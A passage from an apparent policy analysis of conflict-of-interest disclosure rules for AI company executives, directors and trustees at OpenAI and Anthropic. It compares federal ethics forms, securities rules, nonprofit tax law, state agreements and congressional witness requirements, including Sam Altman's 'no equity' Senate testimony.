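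| A seat on another firm's board | Exempt | The firm's interests count as the official's |
| Small shareholdings | Exempt below ten percent, whatever their value | Exempt only below fixed dollar limits, and only if the shares are publicly traded |
| What brings the rule into play | A deal worth more than $120,000 | A matter that directly and predictably affects the interest |
| What it requires | Publication | Staying out of the matter, unless the official gets a waiver |

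A company that copied Section 208 would not cover every safety-relevant decision, because the rule applies only when a decision's effect on the official's interest is direct and predictable. A decision to buy power from Helion's competitor might qualify. A pause in training would affect Helion only if it reduced OpenAI's demand for electricity and that reduction changed a contract. The regulations exclude long or speculative chains like this, so a company worried about pauses would need a broader test.

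The strictness of the ethics rule also has a drawback, since an executive who has spent years investing in energy and computing would have to sell most of those stakes or accept a much narrower role. Government accepts this because officials exercise public power, and the same reasoning applies to company decisions that put other people at risk.

### What a register would list

A register of interests is a regular filing that lists all of a person's significant holdings and positions, whereas a report under Item 404 is required only when there is a deal. The main American model is OGE Form 278e, which senior federal officials file when they take office, every year while they serve, and when they leave. Ethics officials review it and the public can obtain a copy.

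The form covers positions outside government, investments, income, debts, gifts, and agreements with past or future employers. It generally includes any investment worth more than $1,000 held by the official, their spouse or their dependent children. Officials also report most share purchases and sales during the year, usually within 30 to 45 days.

Its treatment of private funds is particularly useful for AI companies. An official may list a fund by name alone if the fund is widely held, it is either publicly traded or widely diversified, and the official has no control over its investments. For other funds, the official must list the underlying holdings too. Altman could not use this exception for a fund he manages, so if he had to file, he would have to list the startups in it. Such a filing would have shown OpenAI's directors his stake in the rocket maker Stoke Space before he reportedly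 approached the company about data centres in orbit.

The form is less informative about the size of holdings. Officials report values in bands, the highest of which is "over $50 million", so Altman's $1.65 billion in Helion would look the same as a stake of $51 million. For assets that belong only to a spouse or dependent child, the top band starts at $1 million. An annual disclosure can also go out of date quickly, as the jump in Altman's Cerebras shares showed. A company adapting the form could fix both problems by asking for estimated values and requiring an update after any large change.

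A register also doesn't show which holdings matter. In a list of 80 startups, readers might overlook Helion among dozens of companies that will never deal with OpenAI. The board would still need someone to compare the list with upcoming contracts and safety decisions.

### A marriage and a safety strategy

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs its board, and her brother Dario is its chief executive and a director. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that the company hired her husband, Holden Karnofsky, in January 2025 to help develop its safety strategy. Anthropic had not announced the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it when they asked.

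Karnofsky has an indirect interest in Anthropic's share price through his wife, one of the company's seven co-founders. *'Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth'* (Dina, 2026) reported that each co-founder owned about 2% of the company. If they own equal amounts, later figures for their charitable pledges imply that each holds about $20 billion in shares at the offering price. If Karnofsky were a government official, Section 208 would treat his wife's entire stake as his own, and he could not advise on Anthropic at all.

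Applying that rule inside the company would be absurd, since most of Anthropic's staff own its shares. The family tie is a different problem, because a colleague who thinks Karnofsky's advice is too lenient has to challenge the president's husband, who is also the chief executive's brother-in-law. Karnofsky may also find it harder than an ordinary employee would to tell the president and chief executive that a release should wait. But a spouse might be more willing to give unwelcome advice in private, and Karnofsky had worked on AI risk for years before he joined. No public evidence shows that the relationship changed a decision.

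Item 404 requires Anthropic to disclose part of this now that it is a listed company. PwC's *Section 230. Item 404* reproduces an SEC staff answer that a company must report the pay of a director's child who works there and earns more than $120,000 a year, because the child is a related person with a material interest in that pay. The same reasoning covers a director's husband, so readers would learn that Anthropic employs Karnofsky and how much it pays him, but not which safety decisions he works on.

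Karnofsky's own disclosures have gone further than the law. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he ran, awarded OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's public account of the grant disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, including Dario. Section 208 doesn't cover fiancées or housemates, though a separate federal rule on impartiality covers household members.

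In work he published in 2024, Karnofsky also disclosed that he had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who used to work at OpenAI. The public knows this only because he chose to disclose it. A stake in OpenAI would give an Anthropic executive an interest in a rival. Item 404 would almost certainly not reveal that stake, because it would apply only if the two companies had a deal, and even a multibillion-dollar holding would be far below the threshold of ten percent of OpenAI. Form 278e would require the stake to be listed.

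### Directors with jobs elsewhere

Outside directors are supposed to check a chief executive's conflicts, but in a small industry they often have their own. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was a co-founder of Gray Swan when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The startup tests AI models for security weaknesses and has held public contests to break models, including some of OpenAI's. Kolter soon became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release.

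Kolter's expertise is an obvious reason to give him that role. But the role also puts him in a position to favour the kind of testing that Gray Swan sells, though this doesn't mean he has done so. OpenAI's staff might also hesitate to drop a tester with ties to the person who oversees their work. If OpenAI were listed and paid Gray Swan more than $120,000, it would have to consider whether Kolter's interest was material. A stake of less than ten percent would be exempt unless he had another interest in the deal, such as a paid position at Gray Swan. A contest that Gray Swan ran without payment might not count as a deal, even if the results helped it win other customers.

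When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Adam D'Angelo was both a director of OpenAI and chief executive of Quora, a customer and competitor of OpenAI. Quora's Poe service sells access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, and lets people build their own. Eleven days before the dismissal, OpenAI announced a similar feature for building chatbots. Some observers wondered whether this had influenced D'Angelo's vote, but nobody produced evidence that it had, and he stayed on the board after Altman's return.

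Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board that month, also runs Sierra, a startup that builds customer-service software on models from OpenAI and others. The chief executive of a company like this can gain from a model's early release or a low price for access to it. The exemption for outside directorships does not apply to executives, so a listed OpenAI would probably have to report large sales to Quora or Sierra. It would not have to report that a leader of either company took part in a discussion about when to release a model that company was waiting for.

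### Votes without ownership

Shares carry both economic value and votes, and Anthropic has separated the two in several ways. Rijo found in the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus that two charities that own its shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote those shares. The charities keep the economic value, so he does not gain financially from these shares when their price rises. The proxies increase his influence over the company, which can also be a secondary interest.

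The proxies probably have little practical effect for now. The co-founders' special share already lets them outvote everyone else on general matters, and the charities' votes do not help choose the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The proxies would matter more if the founders disagreed or the special share lost its power. Item 404 would not treat an existing proxy as a payment to Amodei, but a separate rule on share ownership counts shares that a person can vote, even if someone else gets the dividends. Anthropic also had to file the proxy agreements. Section 208 is about financial interests, so it would not cover the arrangement unless Amodei also served as an officer or trustee of the charities.

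Anthropic's trust has the opposite aim of giving power to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic originally described it as having five "financially disinterested" members. When the economist Ben Bernanke became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity in the company and do not share in its profits.

This is stricter than anything in Item 404, because it removes an interest instead of disclosing it. It also removes the largest incentive to put the share price ahead of safety. But it covers only the trustees' interest in Anthropic, so they could comply while owning shares in suppliers such as Broadcom or Google. A trustee with a large stake in a supplier would have a reason to prefer directors who want to buy more computing power. Nothing suggests that any trustee has such a stake, but a register of their interests would show whether one does.

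Anthropic's listing has also made "no equity" harder to define. Funds that track the whole US stock market will tend to buy its shares, and trustees may have retirement savings in those funds. If Anthropic made up 1% of such a fund, a trustee with $1 million in it would indirectly own $10,000 of Anthropic. Few trustees would choose different board members to protect that sum, so an exemption for diversified funds, like the one in the government's conflict-of-interest rules, would be sensible.

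Disclosure rules may also miss the interests of a trustee's employer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the appointment of Stubbs, the newest trustee, in October. Under Section 208, Harvard's financial interests would count as those of its employees. If its endowment bought Anthropic shares, a trustee who worked there would have an indirect interest by the government's standard, even if they owned no shares themselves. The influence on one professor would probably be slight, and disclosure to the other trustees should be enough.

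### Shares promised to charity

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values those pledges at $112 billion at the offering price. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

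The founders' legal interest in the shares is therefore the same as before the pledge. Even if they keep their promise, a founder with $20 billion would have $4 billion left. If a pause in training lowered the share price by 2%, that founder's holding would lose $400 million, of which $320 million would have gone to charity. A founder who cared only about their own wealth would be much less worried about the pause than before the pledge. One who cared a great deal about the charities might be just as worried, and might find it easier to justify continuing the training.

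Anthropic's own giving creates a similar incentive. It has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offering price. The next addition could come at about $124.50 a share, when the extra 2% would be worth roughly $42 billion. Directors who want to fund good causes therefore have a reason to want a higher share price, even if they own no shares.

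About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme, and the company matches the gifts of longer-serving employees three to one. If one of these employees pledges $1 million of shares, they direct $4 million to charity, so a 2% fall in the share price costs the charities $80,000 rather than the $20,000 it would cost without the match. The match therefore gives employees more reason to care about the price, as well as making them more generous.

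Securities rules reveal little about these promises to donate shares. Companies must disclose shares that their directors and executive officers have "pledged", but that means pledged as collateral for a loan. The concern is that a lender might suddenly sell them. Directors and senior officers must report a completed gift of their company's shares within two business days. A promise to give shares later has no such deadline, and on Form 278e the founder would simply list the shares as their own property.

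A founder can remedy this conflict by giving the shares outright to an independent charity. With no proxy and no power to take the shares back, the founder gives up both the money and the votes. A donor-advised fund is only a partial remedy. The donor gives up ownership but keeps a say in which charities benefit, and the fund has no minimum annual payout. If the fund keeps the shares for years, the donor can still hope the price rises so that the charities receive more.

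A completed gift of shares can also pass the conflict to the recipient. Some donors at Anthropic may want to support organisations that research AI safety or test AI models. If one of these organisations keeps Anthropic shares in its reserves, it loses money if it publishes a finding that alarms investors. It could sell the shares immediately, but it might still hope for another donation.

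## What nonprofit law requires of insiders

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has no shareholders who could sell their shares or sue if its directors enriched themselves. Instead, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can tax insiders who take too much from a charity, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of the people it is meant to benefit. Members of the public generally can't bring such suits themselves, but anyone can read a charity's tax return.

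The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Nonprofit law therefore seems well suited to concerns about AI safety, because harm to outsiders counts even if investors lose nothing. But most nonprofit disclosure rules cover the charity's own dealings, while the company it controls buys the chips, signs the power contracts and releases the models.

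### The public tax return

Most large charities file a public return, Form 990, every year. In Part VI, a charity states whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether its directors, officers and key employees must disclose potential conflicts annually, and how it enforces the policy. Federal tax law doesn't require such a policy, but a charity without one has to say so on the form. A charity that has a policy doesn't have to publish it or anything its insiders disclosed under it.

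Specific deals go in Schedule L, an attachment about dealings with "interested persons". Under instructions from the IRS for tax years from 2024 onward, these include:

- directors, officers and key employees, and former ones whom the charity has to list on its return
- whoever created or founded the charity
- donors of at least $5,000 in that year whom the charity has to report
- family members of any of these people
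- firms in which these people together own more than 35%

Charities report loans and grants to interested persons whatever the amount. They report other business deals with interested persons if payments between the two exceed $100,000 in a year, or if payments on a single deal exceed $10,000 or 1% of the charity's revenue, whichever is greater. They report wages paid to an insider's relative if those exceed $10,000.

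The 35% rule is much looser than the 10% rule in securities law. Sam Altman owns roughly a third of Helion, so his stake alone could fall just short of 35%. Whether Helion meets the threshold might depend on how much of it Greg Brockman, who is also an interested person, owns. Altman's years as Helion's chairman would make no difference, because a board seat generally doesn't count.

A charity only has to make a reasonable effort to find these deals. Sending insiders a yearly questionnaire is enough, even if the charity relies on an answer that turns out to be false. On the public schedule, the charity writes "substantial contributor" in place of the name of anyone who is an interested person only because of a donation.

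### Taxes on deals with insiders

Section 4958 of the tax code penalises "excess benefit transactions", in which a public charity gives an insider more than it gets back. It covers anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, along with their family members and any firm in which they own more than 35%. The insider must repay the excess with interest and owes a tax of 25% of the excess, plus another 200% if they don't repay in time. Managers who knowingly approved the transaction owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction.

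A charity can gain a presumption that a deal was fair by taking three steps:

1. People with no conflict of interest approve the deal in advance.
2. They rely on suitable data about comparable deals.
3. They record the reasons for their decision at the time.

The IRS can still rebut the presumption with contrary evidence. The first step resembles the approval by disinterested directors that protects a deal under Delaware law, but the second step, obtaining comparable data, is an additional requirement. Such data are easy to find for a chief executive's salary but much harder for electricity from a type of power station that nobody has yet run commercially.

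Section 4941 is far stricter. It bars private foundations, charities that usually get their money from one family or company, from most dealings with insiders, even at a fair price. The main exception is reasonable pay for necessary professional services. The insider owes 10% of the whole amount involved for each year until they undo the deal, and 200% if they never do.

Suppose a charity buys computer chips worth $2 million from a firm that one of its directors owns.

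| | Public charity (section 4958) | Private foundation (section 4941) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It pays $2 million | No tax | $200,000 a year |
| It pays $3 million | $250,000 | $300,000 a year |
| Further tax if it paid $3 million and the firm never corrects the deal | $2 million | $6 million |

A flat ban on deals with insiders can stop a charity from accepting a bargain, but it means nobody has to judge whether the price was fair. For AI safety, that may be the wrong question, because a testing firm owned by a director could charge the market rate and still test the model leniently. The ban could become relevant to Anthropic, whose founders have promised most of their shares to charity. If one of them set up a private foundation, the foundation could not buy computing time from a firm that the founder controlled.

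The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the ban does not apply to it. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* how it kept that status after the 2025 restructuring. A charity of this type normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public. OpenAI's nonprofit reported 87% on its 2024 return, based on only $7.7 million of gifts out of $8.9 million of total support over five years.

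The Foundation's stake in OpenAI does not count as support, but dividends from it would. If the company had paid a dividend of $100 million in that period, the public's share of support would have dropped to about 7%. Selling shares would not have had this effect, because the calculation leaves out gains on sales. Losing public charity status would be a bigger problem for the Foundation than section 4941, because it might have to give up control of OpenAI. A private foundation and its insiders can generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them.

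### State self-dealing law

Charities incorporated in California face stricter rules than those incorporated in Delaware. Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code covers deals in which a director has a material financial interest. Unless the attorney general or a court approves such a deal, the other directors must approve it knowing about the interest, and it must be fair and for the charity's benefit. They must also conclude, after a reasonable investigation, that the charity could not get better terms elsewhere with reasonable effort. Under section 5227, no more than 49% of the board may be people the charity has paid in the past year for work other than serving as a director, or relatives of such people.

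Neither section seems to apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a Delaware corporation and a corporation's home state generally governs its internal affairs. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is consistent with this, defining the directors' duties of loyalty and care by Delaware law. California's attorney general still supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state, and could act if insiders misused the Foundation's assets.

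The 49% limit would have made little difference, because OpenAI's nonprofit counted eight of its nine directors at the end of 2024 as independent. The ninth was presumably Altman. The duty to look for better terms might have mattered more, but only for deals the charity itself made.

Delaware's section 144 also applies to nonprofits, with members taking the place of stockholders. The Foundation's members are its directors, who elect the board. Approval by disinterested members would therefore come from the same people as approval by the board.

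### What OpenAI's nonprofit reported

According to the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, directors and officers complete a conflicts disclosure form every year, and the audit committee oversees the policy. Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury in November 2025. Outsiders don't know what the form covers, and OpenAI makes no documents public "except as required by law".

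The nonprofit answered "no" to every question about deals with interested persons, although OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion and its content deal with Reddit that year. The answers appear to be correct, because those deals were made by OpenAI's business and not by the nonprofit, which had one employee and less than $700,000 in revenue.

The nonprofit's own grants are a better test of Schedule L. In 2024 it gave $950,000 for AI safety research to Carnegie Mellon University, where its director Zico Kolter is a professor, and $518,000 for the same purpose to Harvard, where Lawrence Summers, then also a director, taught. The return lists both grants but doesn't connect them to the two directors, because Schedule L exempts grants to other charities. There is no sign of favouritism. Many other universities received similar grants, and OpenAI opened the programme before Kolter joined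 the board. But the federal ethics rules for officials would have required both men to stay out of decisions about those grants.

The return also omits required details about pay. The eight outside directors each received between about $53,000 and $144,000, all of it from OpenAI's business side, which they were supposed to oversee on the charity's behalf. Fees of this size are ordinary for directors. OpenAI also reported that three people listed in the return took part in an arrangement that gave them profits interests, a form of equity, in a related organisation. It didn't name them or give the amounts, as Form 990 requires, so readers can't tell whether any outside director was among the three.

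Even a "yes" on the form can mislead. OpenAI answered "yes" when asked whether it had followed a written policy or procedure for joint ventures with taxable businesses. It then explained that it had no written joint venture policy for its for-profit subsidiaries but had taken other precautions, such as keeping control of them. Readers should probably be just as careful with its "yes" on enforcing the conflict policy, which they cannot check.

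### Which executives count as insiders

Altman is an interested person of the Foundation because he held office there. A job at the company does not by itself make someone an interested person.

| Person or organisation | Interested person of the Foundation? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Director, president and chief executive of the nonprofit when he signed the return |
| Greg Brockman | Yes | Founder and former director |
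| Elon Musk | Probably | Founder, although he left the board in 2018 |
| The company's head of research | No, unless they also founded the charity or hold a post there | Works only for the company |
| Helion | Unclear | Depends on whether insiders together own more than 35% |
| Carnegie Mellon University | No | Another charity |

Under these rules, the Foundation would have to report a $150,000 purchase from a firm owned by Musk, who has not helped run OpenAI for years, but not the same purchase from a firm owned by the head of research, who may influence the release of every model.

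Two rules do extend to the company. One is for counting independent directors, which charities do partly by using Schedule L, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. A director isn't independent if they had a deal with a related company that would go on Schedule L if that company were filing. Bret Taylor, for example, would not be independent if he owned more than 35% of his startup Sierra and it paid OpenAI more than $100,000 in a year. But charities publish only the total number of independent directors, so nobody outside can check the reasoning for each one.

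The other is section 4958, which covers benefits a charity provides "directly or indirectly". Under Treasury regulations, these include benefits from a company the charity controls by owning more than half of its stock, by votes or by value. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI's equity, but its special share lets it choose the board. If OpenAI overpaid a firm Altman owned, the IRS could argue that the tax applies. OpenAI could reply that a share with such limited voting rights does not amount to control under the regulations. A deal at a fair price would not trigger the tax or appear on Schedule L.

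Publication is also slow. Altman signed the return for 2023, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), on November 13, 2024, and the one for 2024 on November 17, 2025. Both dates are close to the IRS's extended deadline. A deal made in December 2024 would therefore have stayed out of public view for about 11 months, and one made that January for about 22, long enough for a developer to train and release several models.

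The return for 2025 reached the press in December 2026. According to a New York Times story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation valued its stake and share rights at $167 billion and reported about $41 million in grants. In its 2024 return, the nonprofit had reported total assets of $14.7 million, even though investors already valued OpenAI's business at $157 billion. The 2024 return therefore didn't show how much money depended on the decisions of the people it listed.

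Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not appear to file returns of this kind. Anthropic describes it as a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim, and has not presented it as a tax-exempt charity. The public therefore learns about the trustees' finances mainly from Anthropic's own statements and securities filings.

### The agreements with the attorneys general

In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In their petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, they warned that the pursuit of profit was creating conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. That October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's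 restructuring in return for several commitments.

Several of these concern the independence of the people in charge:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, initially Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
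- At least one more Foundation director must stay off the company's board, starting within a year of the restructuring.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment.
- OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies.
- Directors who serve on both boards must have yearly training on their duties to each.

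The standard of independence is better suited to AI than the one in Form 990. It has no 35% rule or dollar threshold, so a modest stake in a chip supplier could disqualify a director. But the company's board decides who meets the standard, and it doesn't apply to executives. The agreement also doesn't define "robust".

The rule about safety decisions is unusually strict, since it appears to bar directors from considering their private investments as well as the stockholders' profits. It is also hard to enforce. Adam D'Angelo, who runs OpenAI's customer Quora, sits on the Safety and Security Committee, according to Inside Philanthropy. He could sincerely try to ignore Quora's interests and still be influenced by them, and the agreement does not require him to leave the room. The ban on joining the company's board does not address Kolter's ties to the testing firm Gray Swan.

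Apart from those two seats, Foundation directors may serve on both boards. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, worried that too much overlap would make it hard to tell whose interests the board was serving, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also found that the Foundation's governance alarmed nonprofit leaders more than its size did. The problem is clearest when the charity and the company want different things. For example, California's agreement obliges the company to give the Foundation staff time and access to its technology for free, within reason. The Foundation's board has the final word if they disagree, but most of its members could also be directors of the company.

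The restructuring raised the same issue, because it divided OpenAI's value between the charity and everyone else. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to EyesOnOpenAI, complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got a fair share. The Delaware Department of Justice hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser to analyse the transaction. This partly answers the complaint, but the department's announcement gave no valuation, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the Foundation's share was fair.

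Neither state required OpenAI to publish its conflict policy or report its leaders' outside holdings. Under the California agreement, OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain major changes, such as a sale of control, but a contract with a chief executive's energy startup is not one of them. California's attorney general can raise such matters in regular meetings, held twice a year with Foundation directors and quarterly with senior people from the company. The attorney general could also ask for the yearly conflict forms at these meetings or demand them in an investigation, but the public would not necessarily learn what they contained.

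## What Congress asks witnesses about their own interests

Executives also describe their finances to Congress, where their testimony can influence the laws that will govern their companies. The House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to file a short disclosure, while the Senate leaves the matter to its committees. Neither chamber has a general rule requiring witnesses to list their shareholdings. Sam Altman's best-known statement about his finances was his answer to a senator's offhand question about his pay.

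### The House rule

Clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI, the "Truth in Testimony" rule, applies to anyone who testifies in a nongovernmental capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out what these witnesses must include with their written statements:

- a curriculum vitae
- any federal grants or contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing, with their amounts and sources
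- any related contracts, grants or payments from foreign governments over the same period, with the amounts and countries
- whether the witness is a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject

The committee must publish the disclosure at least 24 hours before the testimony "to the extent practicable", and no later than a day after it. It may redact details to protect the witness's privacy or security. According to King & Spalding's *119th Congress House Rules Key Oversight Provisions*, the public can read the forms in the House's online document repository, though sometimes only after the hearing.

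The rule does not cover personal shareholdings. An executive who owns a third of a chip supplier but has no position there does not have to report the stake, while one who sits on the supplier's board may have to report the seat even without owning any shares. Item 404, the SEC's rule on related-party transactions, can require disclosure of a transaction with a company in which an executive owns a large stake, but generally not if the executive's only tie to the company is a board seat.

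If Altman had testified about AI to a House committee in May 2023, he would have had to report his position at OpenAI and probably his role in the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he legally owned at the time. He would have had to report his position as chairman of Helion, a fusion company, only if Helion counted as having an interest in the hearing. His shares in Helion and in the payments company Stripe would not have appeared on the form.

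The rule has a gap even for the kinds of money it covers. The clause, as quoted on a witness form from House Science Committee Democrats, applies to payments received "by the witness or by an entity represented by the witness", so a researcher who testifies as an individual can leave out money that went to their employer. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a review by the watchdog group POGO of forms filed with three House committees, concluded that the rule does not capture all potential foreign conflicts of interest. It also notes that each committee is responsible for making its own witnesses comply.

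In 2021 Jim Banks, a Republican congressman, proposed closing this gap. According to Axios' *First look* (2021), his resolution would have required all House witnesses to list foreign governments that gave money to the think tanks and research organisations employing them, even when testifying as individuals. It would also have barred witnesses who knowingly and wilfully failed to comply, according to a summary on Legilist, a site that tracks legislation. But it would have replaced the question about fiduciary roles, the only part of the form likely to reveal an AI executive's outside positions, with a narrower one about organisations that receive foreign money. The House did not adopt the resolution.

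House committees can add their own disclosure requirements if these are consistent with the House rules. The Natural Resources Committee requires witnesses to disclose litigation involving the federal government. The Foreign Affairs Committee requires them to disclose foreign contracts they are still negotiating, which would be a useful model for disclosing executives' stakes in possible suppliers. A committee that holds hearings on AI could therefore ask witnesses about their shareholdings without waiting for the whole House to act.

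### What the Senate leaves to its committees

The Senate's standing rules require most committees to obtain a witness's written statement at least a day before the hearing. The rules do not require the witness to disclose any interests, though a committee can ask for more. Senators demand far more from nominees for public office. The Judiciary Committee asks judicial nominees for a statement of their net worth, and nominees to senior executive posts file Form 278e, the federal government's financial disclosure report.

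Nominees are seeking public power, while witnesses only offer information and opinions, which is a fair reason to ask witnesses to disclose less. But an AI chief executive's advice to senators on how to regulate AI may have more effect than the decisions of many officials who have to file the form.

A witness's written statement can leave out relevant financial interests. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his written statement to a Judiciary subcommittee, Altman (2023) presented OpenAI's structure as a reason to trust the company, partly because its independent directors held no equity in it. That test of independence ignores stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and customers. Altman also gave the example of Stripe, a customer that used GPT-4 to help with customer support and fraud detection, but that passage did not mention that he was an early investor in Stripe. No Senate rule required him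 to mention it, and Stripe may have been a natural example to choose. Still, a senator reading the list of customers could not tell from it that Altman owned part of one of them.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

At the hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no, and that he was "paid enough for health insurance" and had "no equity in OpenAI."

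Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI, because a fund of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, had invested in it. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported that at a conference five weeks after the hearing, Altman again said he had no stake, and that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" fraction of an investment through Y Combinator. Robison wrote that Altman had given the New York Times the same answer that March, before the hearing. OpenAI's website also mentioned the Y Combinator interest.

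In 2024 Altman revealed that he had once held a second small interest, through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and had since sold it. If he still owned it in May 2023, his answer to Kennedy left out two funds.

Altman's answer to Kennedy came up again at the Musk trial in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman for telling the Senate that he had no equity without mentioning his indirect interest. Altman confirmed that he held an interest through Y Combinator. Bloomberg Government noted that he has repeatedly denied having a *direct* stake, but his answer to Kennedy did not include that word.

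Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination. That description doesn't fit this allegation very well, because Altman had just confirmed the interest. Some of the coverage was unfair to him too. iWired News' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026) presented the Y Combinator stake as something he had admitted for the first time, almost three years after Robison reported it.

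The omission was probably minor financially. Altman said the interest was too small to matter, and his holdings in Stripe and Helion were far more valuable. The effect on his audience may have been larger. Most chief executives who testify about their industry obviously profit from it, so senators can discount what they say, but Altman's answer suggested that he was an exception. The claim to have no equity also mattered inside OpenAI. Robison reported that Altman had initially chosen not to hold a stake so that a majority of the board would remain independent of the company.

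### Why a misleading answer is hard to punish

Two federal crimes could apply to false testimony. A witness commits perjury by stating under oath something material that they do not believe to be true. Section 1001 of the criminal code punishes anyone, under oath or not, who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the government or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme. Both crimes normally carry up to five years in prison.

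In Congress, Section 1001 covers only committee investigations and reviews, and administrative matters, which include documents that a law or rule requires people to submit. A general hearing about AI policy might fall outside both categories.

A witness can also mislead Congress without saying anything false. The leading case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying about his company's bankruptcy when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but Bronston himself had had a Swiss account for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. It held that a literally true answer is not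 perjury, even if the witness means it to mislead, because the questioner can notice that it doesn't answer the question and ask again.

Altman's statement would be at least as hard to prosecute. He had invested in a fund that owned the shares, so in the usual legal sense he had no equity in OpenAI. A prosecutor would have to prove that he understood "equity" to include what a fund held on his behalf, and that his answer could have influenced the committee's work even though Kennedy had only asked about his pay. His public remarks about Y Combinator would count against any claim that he was trying to hide the investment.

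The Court's reasoning depends on the questioner having time to follow up. Molo could keep returning to the same point in court, but House members normally get five minutes each with a witness, and a senator's time is also short. According to the Congressional Research Service, House committees can allow selected members, or their staff, to question a witness for up to an hour. That would make it easier to get a clear answer, but few members would want to spend the time on a witness's investments during a policy hearing.

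A written disclosure form would make it easier to prosecute witnesses who conceal or lie about their interests. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned concealment convictions because the defendant had no clear legal duty to disclose the facts. A mandatory question on a form creates such a duty. The form would also be a document required by rule, so a deliberate lie on it could well fall under Section 1001 even if a lie at the hearing did not.

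### A question that would have revealed the interest

Kennedy's question was about pay, so even a complete answer need not have included an investment. A question designed to bring out Altman's interests could have been:

> Do you, your spouse or your dependent children own, manage or stand to gain from any interest in OpenAI, or in a business that deals with it, competes with it or is discussing a deal with it? Include interests held through funds, trusts and other companies, and any sold in the past year. How do you hold each one, and what is it worth? Is that list complete?

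The last sentence is there because of *Bronston*. Without it, a witness could truthfully name two investments and leave the audience to assume there were no others. The table applies the question to what Altman held or managed in 2023.

| Interest | Would the House form have covered it? | Would the drafted question? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, through Y Combinator | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Sequoia | No | Yes, if he held it or had sold it within a year |
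| Stripe shares | No | Yes, because Stripe was a customer |
| Helion shares | No, though perhaps his chairmanship | Yes, if the two companies were discussing a deal |
| Control of the OpenAI Startup Fund | Probably | Yes, because he managed it |

Helion is the least certain case. Altman had already proposed it to OpenAI's board as a partner, but he could have argued that the two companies were not in discussions in May 2023. A question about any company he had proposed as a partner would clearly have covered Helion.

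Few people could answer such a question accurately from memory, especially about what their funds own. It would work better to ask it in writing before the hearing. Senators can also send witnesses written questions afterwards, so the subcommittee could have asked Altman for a full answer without using hearing time.

### What FDA advisers and journal authors disclose

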